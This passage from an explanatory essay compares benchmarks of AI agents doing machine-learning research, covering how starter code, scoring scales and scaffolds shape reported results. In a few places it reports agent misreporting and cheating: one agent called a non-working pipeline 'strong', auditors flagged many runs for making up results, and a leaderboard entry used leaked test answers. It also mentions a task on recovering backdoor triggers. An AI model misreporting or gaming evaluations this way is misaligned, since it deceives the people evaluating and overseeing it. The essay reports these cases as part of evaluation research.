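Another invented example shows how this can produce an early lead. An agent completes an experiment every 6 minutes, and each has a 5% chance of improving the program. A person spends the first hour reading the code, then completes an experiment every 30 minutes, each with a 30% chance of improving the program.

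| | After 2 hours | After 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: experiments | 20 | 80 |
| Agent: expected improvements | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Person: experiments | 2 | 14 |
| Person: expected improvements | 0.6 | 4.2 |

Each of the person's changes is six times as likely to help as one of the agent's, but the agent is ahead after two hours. The person has caught up by the eighth hour, because the hour they spent reading is now a smaller share of the total time. A two-hour test would mostly have measured how fast each works.

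The hour of reading is a made-up figure, but people do spend time reading text that an agent reads in seconds. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

An agent's speed helps less when the program runs slowly. If every training run takes three hours, the agent and the person both spend most of the day waiting, and the quality of each idea matters more. On a task like Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent's first successes make its later experiments faster. The script initially runs in 300 seconds, so a two-hour attempt can fit up to 24 full runs. Once it takes 47 seconds, the attempt can fit about 150.

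Without a working program, the agent must write one that runs before it has any score to compare. Speed still helps with writing and debugging, but an agent that never gets a program to run, as happened in most of Claude 3 Opus's attempts at imdb on MLAgentBench, can't benefit from being able to run 20 experiments in two hours. A gap between supplied-code and no-code tasks could therefore appear even if the agent were no better at editing code than at writing it. To check whether speed explains such a gap, a test would have to limit the number of experiments as well as the hours, or report scores by number of experiments.

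### Anthropic's training-speed task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a task very similar to Optimize LLM Foundry. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

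A speedup has no fixed maximum like a pass rate's 100%, and the gap between 3x and 52x looks very different on other scales. The table assumes, for illustration, that the starting code takes 100 minutes to run. Its last row applies RE-Bench's log scoring, using the human's 4x speedup in place of the reference solution's.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Skilled human, 4–8 hours | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
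| Speedup | about 3x | 4x | about 52x |
| Running time | 33 minutes | 25 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Share of running time removed | 67% | 75% | 98% |
| Log score | 0.79 | 1 | 2.85 |

Claude Mythos Preview's speedup is 17 times Claude Opus 4's, but its log score is only 3.6 times as high. If the test only checked whether a model reached a 4x speedup, Claude Opus 4 would on average fall just short and Claude Mythos Preview would pass easily, but the results would not show by how much.

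The size of a speedup also depends on how wasteful the starting code is. Removing a needless step makes a program ten times faster if the step took 90% of the running time, but only 1.1 times faster if it took 10%. Anthropic makes this point and warns against reading the 52x as a speedup of real training runs. It considers the comparisons between models and with the human more informative, because all of them face the same task.

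The comparison between models is more reliable than most in this field because the starting code and the checks stay the same, though Anthropic reports the figures itself and has a commercial interest in them. The comparison with people is weaker. Anthropic gives the human's hours but not Claude's, and it doesn't estimate how far a person would get in a week. It also doesn't say how many experiments Claude ran, so part of the 52x may come from running many more than a person could. That matters to anyone who takes the 52x as a sign that Claude is especially skilled at editing, but not to someone who only wants faster code.

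Anthropic also reports an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment had a fixed floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a fixed ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97%.

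The agents designed all the experiments themselves, so their success didn't depend on being given a single script to speed up. But they worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in an ordinary week. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

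## Research codebases as starting points: MLRC-Bench, FML-bench, ResearchGym and DeltaML-Bench

On RE-Bench and Anthropic's training-speed task, recent models match or beat skilled people at improving a working solution. MLRC-Bench, FML-bench, ResearchGym and DeltaML-Bench also supply research code, but agents must find a better method than the one already in it. Most of the published scores on these four suites are low, so supplied code is not enough for agents to score well.

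### What the agent gets and what it may change

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven competitions from machine-learning conferences. In one, entrants merge two language models into a better one, and in another they make a trained model forget some of its training data. The researchers rewrote each organizer's starter kit so that one command runs and scores a method. The agent may edit only the folder that holds the method. It can read the evaluation scripts but can't see the test data. On most tasks it has 50 steps and five hours, and only the best of eight attempts counts.

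*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses the repositories of five prominent 2025 conference papers, with each paper's new method removed. The data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods used for comparison remain. The agent has to devise a method that beats the strongest of those older methods. In the main test, it had 12 hours and $10 of model use.

The 48 repositories in *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) are closer to what a researcher finds online. The agent receives a paper, its code, the dataset and the published score to beat. Before including a repository, people checked that its training would start on a single GPU, but not that it would reproduce the published score. Some repositories may therefore lack a working baseline, and the agent has to repair them before it can improve anything.

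FML-bench has 18 tasks, each with a fixed list of editable files. Zou and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and program for running experiments. The agents differed only in their search strategy, which is how an agent chooses what to try next. Each run allowed 100 experiments.

| Suite | Starting code | What the agent may edit | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
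| MLRC-Bench | Competition starter kit with a simple baseline | The method folder | Share of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry | 9.3% for the best agent |
| ResearchGym | A paper's repository without its new method | The repository, but not the evaluation | Runs that beat the best supplied method; sub-tasks with a valid result | 1 of 15 runs; 26.5% of sub-tasks |
| DeltaML-Bench | A paper's repository, flaws included | The repository | Percentage gain over the published score, with losses counted as 0 | GPT-5: 10.3% with one scaffold, 2.6% with another |
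| FML-bench | An established codebase with a standard method | A fixed list of files | Gain as a share of the metric's theoretical range, with losses counted as 0 | 0.13 to 0.19 across six strategies |

### Similar percentages, different achievements

The 9.3% on MLRC-Bench is the share of the gap between the baselines and the top human entries that the agent closed, while the 10.3% on DeltaML-Bench is a percentage gain over the baselines. Zhang and colleagues report both measures for MLRC-Bench. Their best agent, Google's gemini-exp-1206 in the MLAB scaffold, closed 9.3% of the gap with an average gain of 25.0% over the baselines, compared with 281% for the top human entries. By percentage gain, this 2024 model appears far ahead of GPT-5 on DeltaML-Bench, but only because the tasks and baselines differ.

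The choice of scale can reverse a ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest average percentage gain of the models on MLRC-Bench, 31.9%, but the worst average share of the human gap, −5.2%. Most of its percentage gain came from one task, recovering the hidden phrases that trigger bad behavior in a language model, where it beat the baseline by 248%. Zhang and colleagues describe that baseline as essentially guessing. On the forgetting task, it scored 59% below the baseline, a loss nearly as large as the best human entry's gain.

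As with MLAgentBench's 10% rule, a strong baseline limits the possible percentage gain. One DeltaML-Bench task has a published accuracy of 93.94%, so even a perfect solution would improve on it by only about 6.5%.

A few tasks dominate the averages on both suites. On MLRC-Bench, Gemini closed 43.1% of the gap in predicting rainfall from satellite images but averaged only 3.7% on the other six tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents did well on rainfall because similar solutions are easy to find online. On DeltaML-Bench, Moukpe and colleagues found that the five tasks with the largest gains accounted for 58% to 98% of all improvement, depending on the model, scaffold and time limit. Even at 58%, an average improvement of 10.3% would mean average gains of about 57% on those five tasks and 5% on the other 43.

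ResearchGym has a measure that flatters the agent, because it divides the agent's score by the authors' score without subtracting the baseline. One task is to train an image classifier on new classes without losing the old ones. The agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy, or 91% of the authors' 88.0%, which sounds close. But the supplied method already reached 86.75%. On the scale used for MLRC-Bench and RE-Bench, the result is

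$$\frac{80.42 - 86.75}{88.01 - 86.75} \approx -5.0$$

so the agent lost about five times as much accuracy as the authors had gained.

The one success in 15 runs is also mixed. The task was to explain which parts of a time series drive a model's prediction, and it has two main metrics. The agent scored 0.589 on the first, above both the baseline (0.448) and the original paper's method (0.463), but its 0.525 on the second was below the baseline's 0.573. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5% improvement, which matches the average of the 31.5% gain on the first metric and the 8.4% loss on the second. Still, they judge the agent's method to be new, and the original paper's solution did not include it.

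### Tuning a method and inventing one

"Improving code" can mean two different skills. Tuning means keeping the method but changing its settings or training schedule, or adding well-known tricks, while inventing means replacing the central idea. In the task on merging two language models, for example, the baseline averages their weights. An agent that tries a 60/40 mix is tuning, while one that finds a new rule for choosing which weights to keep from each model is inventing.

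FML-bench gives the best evidence that agents can tune. Autoresearch, one of its six agents, simply makes a change and keeps it only if the validation score rises. It averaged 0.192, almost the same as the 0.193 of The AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of alternatives in four stages. Zou and colleagues attribute the near-tie to differences between tasks in how often small edits help. Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where small edits often help and sixth on those where they seldom do.

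The explanation is plausible but somewhat circular, since the researchers measured how often edits help from the same runs they were trying to explain. They also did not sort the edits into tuning and invention, so some of the small edits may have contained a new idea. They then built an agent that starts like Autoresearch and explores more widely once it stops improving. It averaged 0.208, a small advantage, but they tested it only on the 18 tasks they had drawn the idea from.

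Agents beat the supplied method far more often on FML-bench than on ResearchGym. Each FML-bench agent ran three times on each task. The average gain was positive in 104 of the 108 agent-task pairs, so at least one run in each of those pairs beat the baseline on unseen test data. On ResearchGym, GPT-5 also had three runs per task but beat the baseline in any of them on only one of the five tasks.

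Much of that difference probably comes from the baselines. Many of the FML-bench baselines are older standard methods that leave plenty of room for improvement. One image classifier, trained with only 200 labeled pictures, starts at 7.9% accuracy. The ResearchGym baselines are the strongest competing methods reported in recent prominent papers, and on the task with new image classes, the original paper improved on the baseline by only 1.3 points. FML-bench also used a newer model and ran experiments for the agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baselines.

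When tuning can't beat a strong baseline, an agent needs a different method, but the agents in ResearchGym rarely proposed one. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on the task with new image classes. In every run, the agent proposed the same method under varying names, combining small trainable add-ons to the network with a penalty for changing the weights that matter most for the old classes. On a task about materials-science text, the agents wrote text-matching rules, whereas human researchers had collected thousands of documents to build a new dataset.

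Garikaparthi and colleagues think that agents often settle on an approach early because of the baselines they see in the code. If so, supplied code has the drawback suggested earlier of keeping an agent close to an existing design. But the researchers did not run agents without the code, and the agents might have converged on the same recipe anyway, since it is well known in the field.

### A good idea is not enough

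A lack of ideas seems to explain only part of the agents' failures. Garikaparthi and colleagues described the removed method to the agent in general terms, without code or settings. The share of sub-tasks with a valid result rose from 26.5% to 56.2%, and on the materials task the agent reached 83% of the original paper's score, compared with 49% in its best run without the hint. But none of the hinted runs beat the supplied baseline, and on the task with new image classes, the hinted run did slightly worse than the best run without a hint.

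In one reinforcement-learning task, the agent had a sound plan but failed to carry it out. The hint described a model that generates synthetic experience for a simulated robot to learn from. The agent's plan followed the hint, but its generator never produced any data, and the store meant to hold it was empty at every check. Meanwhile, the agent wrote that its pipeline was in a "strong state". The robot's average return was 71, against about 3,400 for the baseline and 4,100 for the authors' method.

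Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on MLRC-Bench, giving GPT-4o ideas from winning entries and leading papers. The average share of the gap it closed fell from 5.4% to 3.5%, entirely because of the rainfall task, where GPT-4o had done very well without them. On the other six tasks, human ideas raised its average from −1.6% to 2.1%. They also made it more likely that at least one of several attempts would close 5% of the gap. The ideas helped, but even with a proven approach to follow, the agent left about 98% of the gap open on those six tasks.

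The error analyses suggest why. Gemini fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met when running code on MLRC-Bench. Agents also kept adding to their solutions after the gains had stopped, which made the programs longer and slower.

Even a very simple idea can go wrong in the code. For the merging task, o3-mini replaced the mean of the two models' weights with the median, and its score fell slightly below the baseline. The ordinary median of two numbers is their mean, so the change should have made no difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a median varies more than a mean when there are few models, but a more likely cause is that the median function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, returns the lower of the two middle values. If the agent used that function, it always picked the smaller weight.

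Agents can also fail in another way during long experiments. In one ResearchGym run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started training a model, and the log stopped growing at 12:57. The agent checked the log six times between 20:46 and 22:13 and noticed that its timestamp had not changed. It decided that the output might be delayed and kept waiting for a program that had crashed hours before.

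More time does not seem to solve these problems. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, and the agents spent most of it on retries without getting better results.

Agents therefore have trouble at two stages of inventing a method. They seldom think of one unlike those they are given, and when someone supplies the idea, they often can't turn it into working code. The second failure matters for comparing improving with building, because agents have to write the new method even when the data loader and evaluation script are supplied. These suites therefore test some building even though their tasks start from existing code, and their low scores are at least consistent with a weakness at building.

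### Did the supplied code help?

None of these suites ran the same tasks without the supplied code, so the low scores don't show whether it helped the agents. They might have scored even lower without it. On ResearchGym, the agent produced a valid result on the main sub-task in 12 of 15 runs, and it might have managed far fewer without the data loaders and evaluation scripts.

A better way to test this than counting wins over the baseline would be to count valid results and record how far each falls short of the baseline. With only one win in 15 runs, the number of wins could fall by at most one if the code were taken away. If valid results dropped from 12 to 3, the code would clearly have helped, even if the number of wins stayed the same.

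Agents still got bad results with supplied code, though. As a fraction of the authors' scores, GPT-5 averaged 0.39 over the five ResearchGym tasks, while the best supplied methods averaged about 0.95. An agent that submitted those methods unchanged would have scored more than twice as high as GPT-5, although it wouldn't have improved anything.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried two commercial coding agents. OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.62 with GPT-5.2-Codex, and Claude Code averaged 0.24 with Claude Opus 4.5. Neither seems to have beaten a baseline on any task. Claude Code came closest on the task with new image classes, where it scored 0.985 and the supplied method scored about 0.99.

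The scaffold makes a large difference too. On DeltaML-Bench, Moukpe and colleagues compared a standard scaffold, adapted from METR's, with their own, which searches a tree of solutions and can return to earlier ones. With six hours per run, GPT-5 beat the published score in 9.4% of runs with the standard scaffold and 33.9% with the tree search. With 12 hours, the tree search reached 49.0%. The supplied code was the same throughout, so a low score with one scaffold is weak evidence of what the model could do with that code.

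The tree search did not raise every model's success rate. In 12-hour runs, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded slightly more often with the standard scaffold (22.9%) than with the tree search (19.8%). However, the auditors flagged 47.9% of its standard-scaffold runs for some kind of cheating, such as making up results, and none of its tree-search runs. Moukpe and colleagues don't assess whether the successful changes were new methods, so even the successes behind the 49.0% figure may be mostly tuning.

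### Newer models in researchers' own workspaces

Most of these results come from models that are now several generations old. In *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in November 2026, using starting points messier than a cleaned-up repository. They recruited researchers who had been using AI agents in their own projects, chose a request from each recorded session and restored the workspace to its state when the request was made. The workspaces average 41 files and still contain failed attempts and outdated versions. The agent also gets a summary of earlier decisions that still apply.

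The agent has to carry out the next step, such as repairing a training script or adding a table to a paper. An AI judge grades the work against a checklist averaging 15.6 items, rather than by whether it beats a baseline, and the agent succeeds only if its work passes every item. GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in 66.2% of its runs on the 75 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%. The other five models were below 40%.

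The all-or-nothing rule makes these figures look worse than the work was. GPT-6.1-Sol passed 92.7% of checklist items on average, and most of its failed runs missed only one or two. If it missed items independently at that rate, it would complete a 15.6-item checklist only about 31% of the time:

$$0.927^{15.6} \approx 0.31$$

Its actual rate is twice that, so its mistakes cluster in certain runs.

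Existing code helps an agent, but it also limits what the agent can change. In one task, the agent has to repair a program that no longer trains. Lin and colleagues describe two repairs that restored training. One passed all 20 checks, while the other passed 16 because it had changed calculations that the paper in the workspace required. In another attempt at the same task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced a complex layer of the network with a much simpler one and kept the old name. Both this repair and the one that passed 16 checks would have passed a test that only checked whether the program ran.

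Such losses are common. Three of the weaker models passed about 69% of tasks when the checklist covered only the requested deliverables and general professional standards. Their success rates fell to between 28% and 40% when the checklist also included requirements from earlier decisions and workspace files.

The newest models still do worse at some parts of research than at writing code. GPT-6.1-Sol met all the coding requirements in 85% of the tasks that had any, all the requirements for running experiments in 77%, and all the requirements for designing experiments in 73%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 77%, 67% and 76%. Designing an experiment within an existing project is narrower than inventing a method that beats the published one, so these models could do well on ARE-bench and still fail on ResearchGym.

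## MLE-bench and AIRS-Bench: writing the whole pipeline, then editing it

Agents on ResearchGym and ARE-bench have existing code to build on, while on MLE-bench they have to write all of it themselves. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) also supplies no code and takes its problems from published papers. MLE-bench and AIRS-Bench both give the agent up to 24 hours per task. Once its first program runs, the agent can spend the remaining hours improving it, much as it would on RE-Bench. A score on either suite therefore depends on whether the agent gets a first program to run and how far it then improves that program.

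### Seventy-five contests without starter code

Chan and colleagues screened 586 Kaggle competitions by hand and kept 75, covering 15 kinds of problem, from classifying photographs to finding ink in ancient scrolls. When Kaggle kept the test answers secret, as it often does, the researchers split the public training data into new training and test sets. They compared each agent's score with the contest's final human leaderboard. The agent has to train a model that makes the predictions and can't fill in the answers from its own knowledge.

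In contests with 250 to 999 teams, a team must finish in the top 100 to win bronze. That is the top 40% in the smallest of these contests and the top 10% in the largest. A medal rate of 100% would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests when the researchers checked.

MLE-bench rates 22 contests as low in complexity (under 2 hours), 38 as medium (2 to 10 hours) and 15 as high (over 10 hours), based on the researchers' estimates of the engineering time needed for a sensible solution.

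The table gives the original 2024 results as percentages of attempts that won a medal. Besides AIDE and MLAgentBench's MLAB, the researchers tested OpenHands, a general-purpose coding scaffold.

| Model and scaffold | All | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 16.9 | 34.3 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 8.7 | 19.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 7.6 | 19.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
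| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 3.0 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 4.4 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The breakdown by complexity implies slightly higher totals for the last two rows, 5.1% and 1.3%.

Medal rates fall steeply from low to medium complexity, as expected if agents fail at longer tasks, but both o1-preview and GPT-4o did at least as well on high-complexity contests as on medium ones. One likely reason is that the complexity rating measures the work needed for a sensible solution, while a medal depends on how good the other entrants were. The ratings are therefore only a rough guide to how hard a medal is to win.

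### How AIDE drafts, repairs and improves

AIDE first asks the model for several complete programs, each in a single file. It runs every program and has a model read the output to see whether the program worked and how well it scored on data held back from training. In the version Chan and colleagues used, a program that leaves no submission file also counts as broken. AIDE sends broken programs back to the model with the error message, for up to 20 repairs in a row. When nothing is left to repair, it picks the program with the best score and asks the model to improve it.

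An invented run on the dogs-and-cats contest shows the order of events.

| Program | How AIDE obtained it | Accuracy on held-back images |
|---|---|---|
| A | First draft | None; the program runs out of memory |
| B | Second draft | 95% |
| C | Third draft | 91% |
| D | Repair of A, with smaller batches of images | 93% |
| E | Improvement of B, with a stronger network | 97% |
| F | Improvement of E, with longer training | 96% |
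| G | Improvement of E, averaging two networks | 98% |

Program F is worse than E, so AIDE goes back to E for its next attempt. It keeps every version, so a bad edit wastes only the time spent on it. At the end, AIDE submits G.

Only A, B and C are written from scratch. Chan and colleagues let AIDE produce up to 500 programs per run. If a run began with five drafts and reached that limit, 99% of its programs would be repairs or improvements of earlier ones. "From scratch" therefore describes the start of an MLE-bench run better than the rest.

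Once B works, the agent has most of what a working baseline would have given it. But it also had to write the test that scores its programs. If that test is unreliable, the agent can pick the wrong program. Chan and colleagues saw this when they graded GPT-4o's current best program every hour. The number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a medal-winning program with a worse one.

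Extra time for editing helped GPT-4o only a little. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours, and extending the limit from 24 to 100 hours raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. Starting over seems to have helped more, since at least one of six separate 24-hour runs won a medal in 17.0% of contests. But the comparison favors starting over, because six runs take 144 hours and a contest counts if any of the six submissions wins, even if the agent couldn't have told which one to submit.

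### What it costs to fail at the start

An agent that never produces a valid submission can't win a medal, however well it might have improved a working program. Suppose a share *v* of attempts end in a valid submission and a share *q* of those win a medal. The overall medal rate is then *m* = *vq*. If every attempt had produced a valid submission, and *q* had stayed the same, the medal rate would have risen by

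$$q - m = (1 - v)\,q$$

For o1-preview, *v* is 82.8% and *m* is 16.9%, so *q* is 20.4% and the gain would be 3.5 percentage points. For GPT-4o with AIDE, *v* is 54.9% and the gain would be 7.1 points. The next table shows this calculation for all six agents.

| Model and scaffold | Valid submissions | Medal rate among valid submissions | Gain if all were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 82.8% | 20.4% | 3.5 points |
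| GPT-4o, AIDE | 54.9% | 15.8% | 7.1 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 51.1% | 14.9% | 7.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 27.3% | 11.0% | 8.0 points |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 52.0% | 8.5% | 4.1 points |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 44.3% | 1.8% | 1.0 point |

The calculation assumes that the failed attempts were on contests no harder than the rest, so it probably overstates the gains. Chan and colleagues describe agents running commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk and ended the run, which is more likely with a huge dataset. If the failed attempts would have won medals only half as often as the valid ones, the gains shrink to 1.8 points for o1-preview and 3.6 for GPT-4o with AIDE.

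The formula leaves out other benefits of starter code, including the hours saved on getting a program to run, so it doesn't estimate the code's full value.

Even so, the best agent, o1-preview, made a valid submission that fell short of a medal in 66% of its attempts, and failed to make a valid submission in only about 17%. It produced a file in 98.4% of attempts, so nearly all of its invalid attempts ended with a file that the grader rejected. A supplied script that already writes the file correctly would have prevented many of those rejections. At least one contest also has a sample file with missing columns, so the suite itself may have caused some rejections.

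The table also helps to explain why o1-preview won medals 1.9 times as often as GPT-4o when both used AIDE. It produced valid submissions 1.5 times as often, and those submissions won medals 1.3 times as often. So its lead came more from producing valid submissions than from the quality of those submissions.

Among the three scaffolds, by contrast, GPT-4o produced valid submissions at fairly similar rates, but its valid submissions won medals almost nine times as often with AIDE as with MLAB. Chan and colleagues found that agents in MLAB and OpenHands tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although their instructions were to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until the time ran out. Much of AIDE's advantage therefore probably came from the editing that followed the first working program.

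### AIRS-Bench: a single draft or the whole loop

AIRS-Bench shows the start of a run more directly, because Lupidi and colleagues tested the same models with and without the chance to revise. Its 20 tasks come from 17 machine-learning papers and include answering questions about a text, predicting the properties of molecules and forecasting time series. The agent gets a description, the data and the script that will score its predictions, but no baseline code and no information about the published method or its score.

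In one condition, the model could only write a draft. In the other, it could draft, debug and improve for up to 24 hours on one GPU, always building on the program with the best score. Both conditions used AIRA-dojo, a scaffold that Toledo and colleagues at Meta had developed in a 2025 study of these steps on MLE-bench. AIRA-dojo follows AIDE but also shows the model neighboring programs, to encourage a different approach, and the full history of earlier repairs when it is debugging.

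Scores use a log scale similar to RE-Bench's, where 0 is the worst valid result by any agent on the task and 1 is the published best. Invalid runs count as 0. The last two columns show each model's average score on valid runs, calculated by dividing its overall average by its share of valid runs.

| Model | Valid, one draft | Valid, full loop | Score, one draft | Score, full loop | Score when valid, one draft | Score when valid, full loop |
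|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 64.0% | 85.6% | 0.171 | 0.391 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.0% | 0.161 | 0.402 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 18.3% | 78.1% | 0.057 | 0.309 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.0% | 84.0% | 0.077 | 0.400 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| CWM | 12.3% | 73.5% | 0.041 | 0.287 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Devstral | 5.8% | 50.0% | 0.018 | 0.179 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

For every model except o3-mini, most of the gain from the full loop came from getting a program to work at all. GPT-4o's average score rose more than fivefold. It produced valid results about four times as often, but the valid results scored only 1.3 times as high.

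This comparison probably understates what the later editing achieved, because a single draft is most likely to work on an easy task, while the full loop also produces valid results on harder ones, which lower its average. It also doesn't separate the effect of repairs from that of repeated drafts. If each of GPT-4o's drafts had an independent 18.3% chance of working, eight drafts would give it an 80% chance of at least one valid result without any debugging. In practice, GPT-4o would need more drafts to reach 80%, because some tasks are much harder than others.

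In the MLE-bench calculation, GPT-4o seemed to lose about 7 points to failures to start that remained after hours of drafting and repair. On AIRS-Bench, more than four in five of its single drafts failed. A model that writes poor first drafts can therefore still score fairly well on a no-code suite if its scaffold gives it enough chances.

Agents beat the best published result on 4 of the 20 tasks in at least one run. The tests covered 14 combinations of model and scaffold, each run at least ten times per task, and about 1.6% of the results beat the published best. One task was to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For this, gpt-oss-120b trained two language models and a third, simple model to combine their answers, and reached 93.1% accuracy, compared with the published 90.5%.

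Some published results are easier to beat than others. On a task to predict demand for shared rides, the best published result came from a general forecasting model that had never been trained on that dataset. The agent trained an ordinary recurrent network on it and cut the average error from 1.185 to 1.153. On a third task, the agent beat a 2020 result by fine-tuning a newer language model in the standard way. These successes show that agents can build a complete, competitive solution from known methods, but they are weaker evidence of whether agents can invent new ones.

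All the tested models are well behind those of late 2026, so 4 out of 20 is best read as a minimum for current agents.

### Medal rates since 2024

Scores on MLE-bench have risen more than fourfold since the original tests. The table lists selected entries up to February 2026 from the public leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain. All rates are percentages, and small differences from the figures above come from a slightly different way of counting missing runs.

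| System | Model | Hours | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (October 2024) | o1-preview | 24 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
| AIRA-dojo (May 2025) | o3 | 24 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| Famou-Agent (October 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 62.1 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 43.6 |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 (December 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 75.8 | 57.9 | 40.0 | 59.6 |
| MLEvolve (February 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 |
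| Disarray (February 2026) | Four models combined | 24 | 90.9 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 77.8 |

Disarray's developers reported that the agent used leaked test answers, so the leaderboard flags its entry. Four of the 75 contests have known leaks that make a perfect or nearly perfect score easy. In one, a file of location readings left in the test folder reveals the phone positions the agent is supposed to predict. Four contests can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a medal rate, so these leaks can't explain the overall rise.

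*Pro2 Agent* (2026) later reported medals in 57 of the 75 contests (76.0%), with a limit of 48 hours. MLEvolve with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won medals in 65.3%. Both systems produced a valid submission in every contest.

When *v* is 100%, the formula above gives a gain of zero, so a baseline that only guaranteed a valid submission would not help these systems on contests of this kind. When they fail to win a medal, it is because their working program isn't good enough, which is also how most agents fail on suites that supply code. The inability to produce a valid submission was therefore a weakness of particular models and scaffolds, and the best systems have overcome it on Kaggle contests, which come with clean data and a clear metric.

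It is harder to say how much of the rise reflects skill at building. The contests and many winning solutions are public, and a model that has memorized a solution has something close to hidden starter code. Chan and colleagues checked for this with GPT-4o by rewriting every description to make the contest harder to recognize. The medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. They also found no link between the model's familiarity with a contest's web pages and its performance in that contest. These checks are reassuring for GPT-4o, but newer models may have seen more of this material in training.

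Some reported scores also come from easier conditions. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) reports medals in six of the seven contests in a small subset (85.71%), where the earlier record was five (71.43%). Its agents can also submit candidate solutions to a hidden grader and see the official score, as on most RE-Bench tasks, so the result shouldn't be compared with the leaderboard.

### How much scaffold a strong model needs

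The leaderboard suggests that scaffolds matter a great deal. Famou-Agent gained 16 points between its two entries with the same model and time limit. According to the harness study discussed next, Toledo and colleagues found that AIDE-like systems did better when the search rule and the instructions for each step were designed together.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested whether this still holds for newer models. They changed one part of the scaffold (which they call a "harness") at a time and kept the model, hardware and time limit the same, mostly using the open-weight model GLM 5.2.

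Their first comparison was between two ways for the model to get its first program running, each with a six-hour limit. In the chat version, the model receives the task and an overview of the data and must write the whole program in one reply. The scaffold runs it and returns any error. In the coding-agent version, the model can open files, run commands and test parts of the program while writing it. The coding-agent version did much better with the strongest models, and this was by far the largest effect in the study.

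Some of the early difficulty with no-code tasks may therefore have come from making models write long programs without looking at the data or trying anything out. But access to the computer is not enough. OpenHands let GPT-4o run commands in 2024, and GPT-4o's share of valid submissions was no higher than with AIDE. Newer models probably benefit because they have had far more training in using such tools.

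Other additions made little difference or hurt performance. The researchers tested several of them on 14 contests, starting from a single long session they call Malena. Malena alone won medals in 55.7% of attempts. The rate was 45.2% when it could hand work to assistant agents, 52.4% with three copies working in parallel, and 33.3% when the three copies could also send each other messages.

They then compared Malena with four published scaffolds on 30 contests, after fixing the three leaks and one missing data file in that set. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 47.1% for the best published scaffold. None of the four was significantly better than Malena with any of the strongest models. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, MLEvolve scored slightly higher than Malena, but within the margin of error.

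The researchers designed Malena themselves and acknowledge that they may have tuned it better than its rivals. The confidence intervals are also wide, so more elaborate scaffolds could still help slightly. The results are still consistent with the leaderboard if elaborate scaffolds mainly help models that can't yet manage a long session alone. If so, a no-code score from 2024 or 2025 depends heavily on the scaffold, while one from late 2026 depends more on the model.

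### Starting again or editing what is there

One part of the harness study comes close to comparing building with improving on the same contests. The researchers divided 24 hours into separate coding sessions and varied what each session started from. Under one rule, every session started with an empty folder, and the best result counted. Under another, each session continued from the previous session's program. Under two other rules, sessions built on an earlier program chosen by its score.

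No rule was significantly better than the others. The largest difference was between a rule that balances promising programs against neglected ones and always starting again, with the balancing rule ahead by 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard (95% interval −1.4 to 6.6). Sessions that always started again did well early but made slower progress later, which may mean that some contests need repeated refinement.

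A strong model therefore did little better when it worked from its own earlier program than when it started again. This does not quite test the value of supplied code, because an expert's program, unlike the agent's own, could contain ideas that the agent would not have had. Starting again also gives the agent several chances to find a good approach, which makes up for some of the repeated work.

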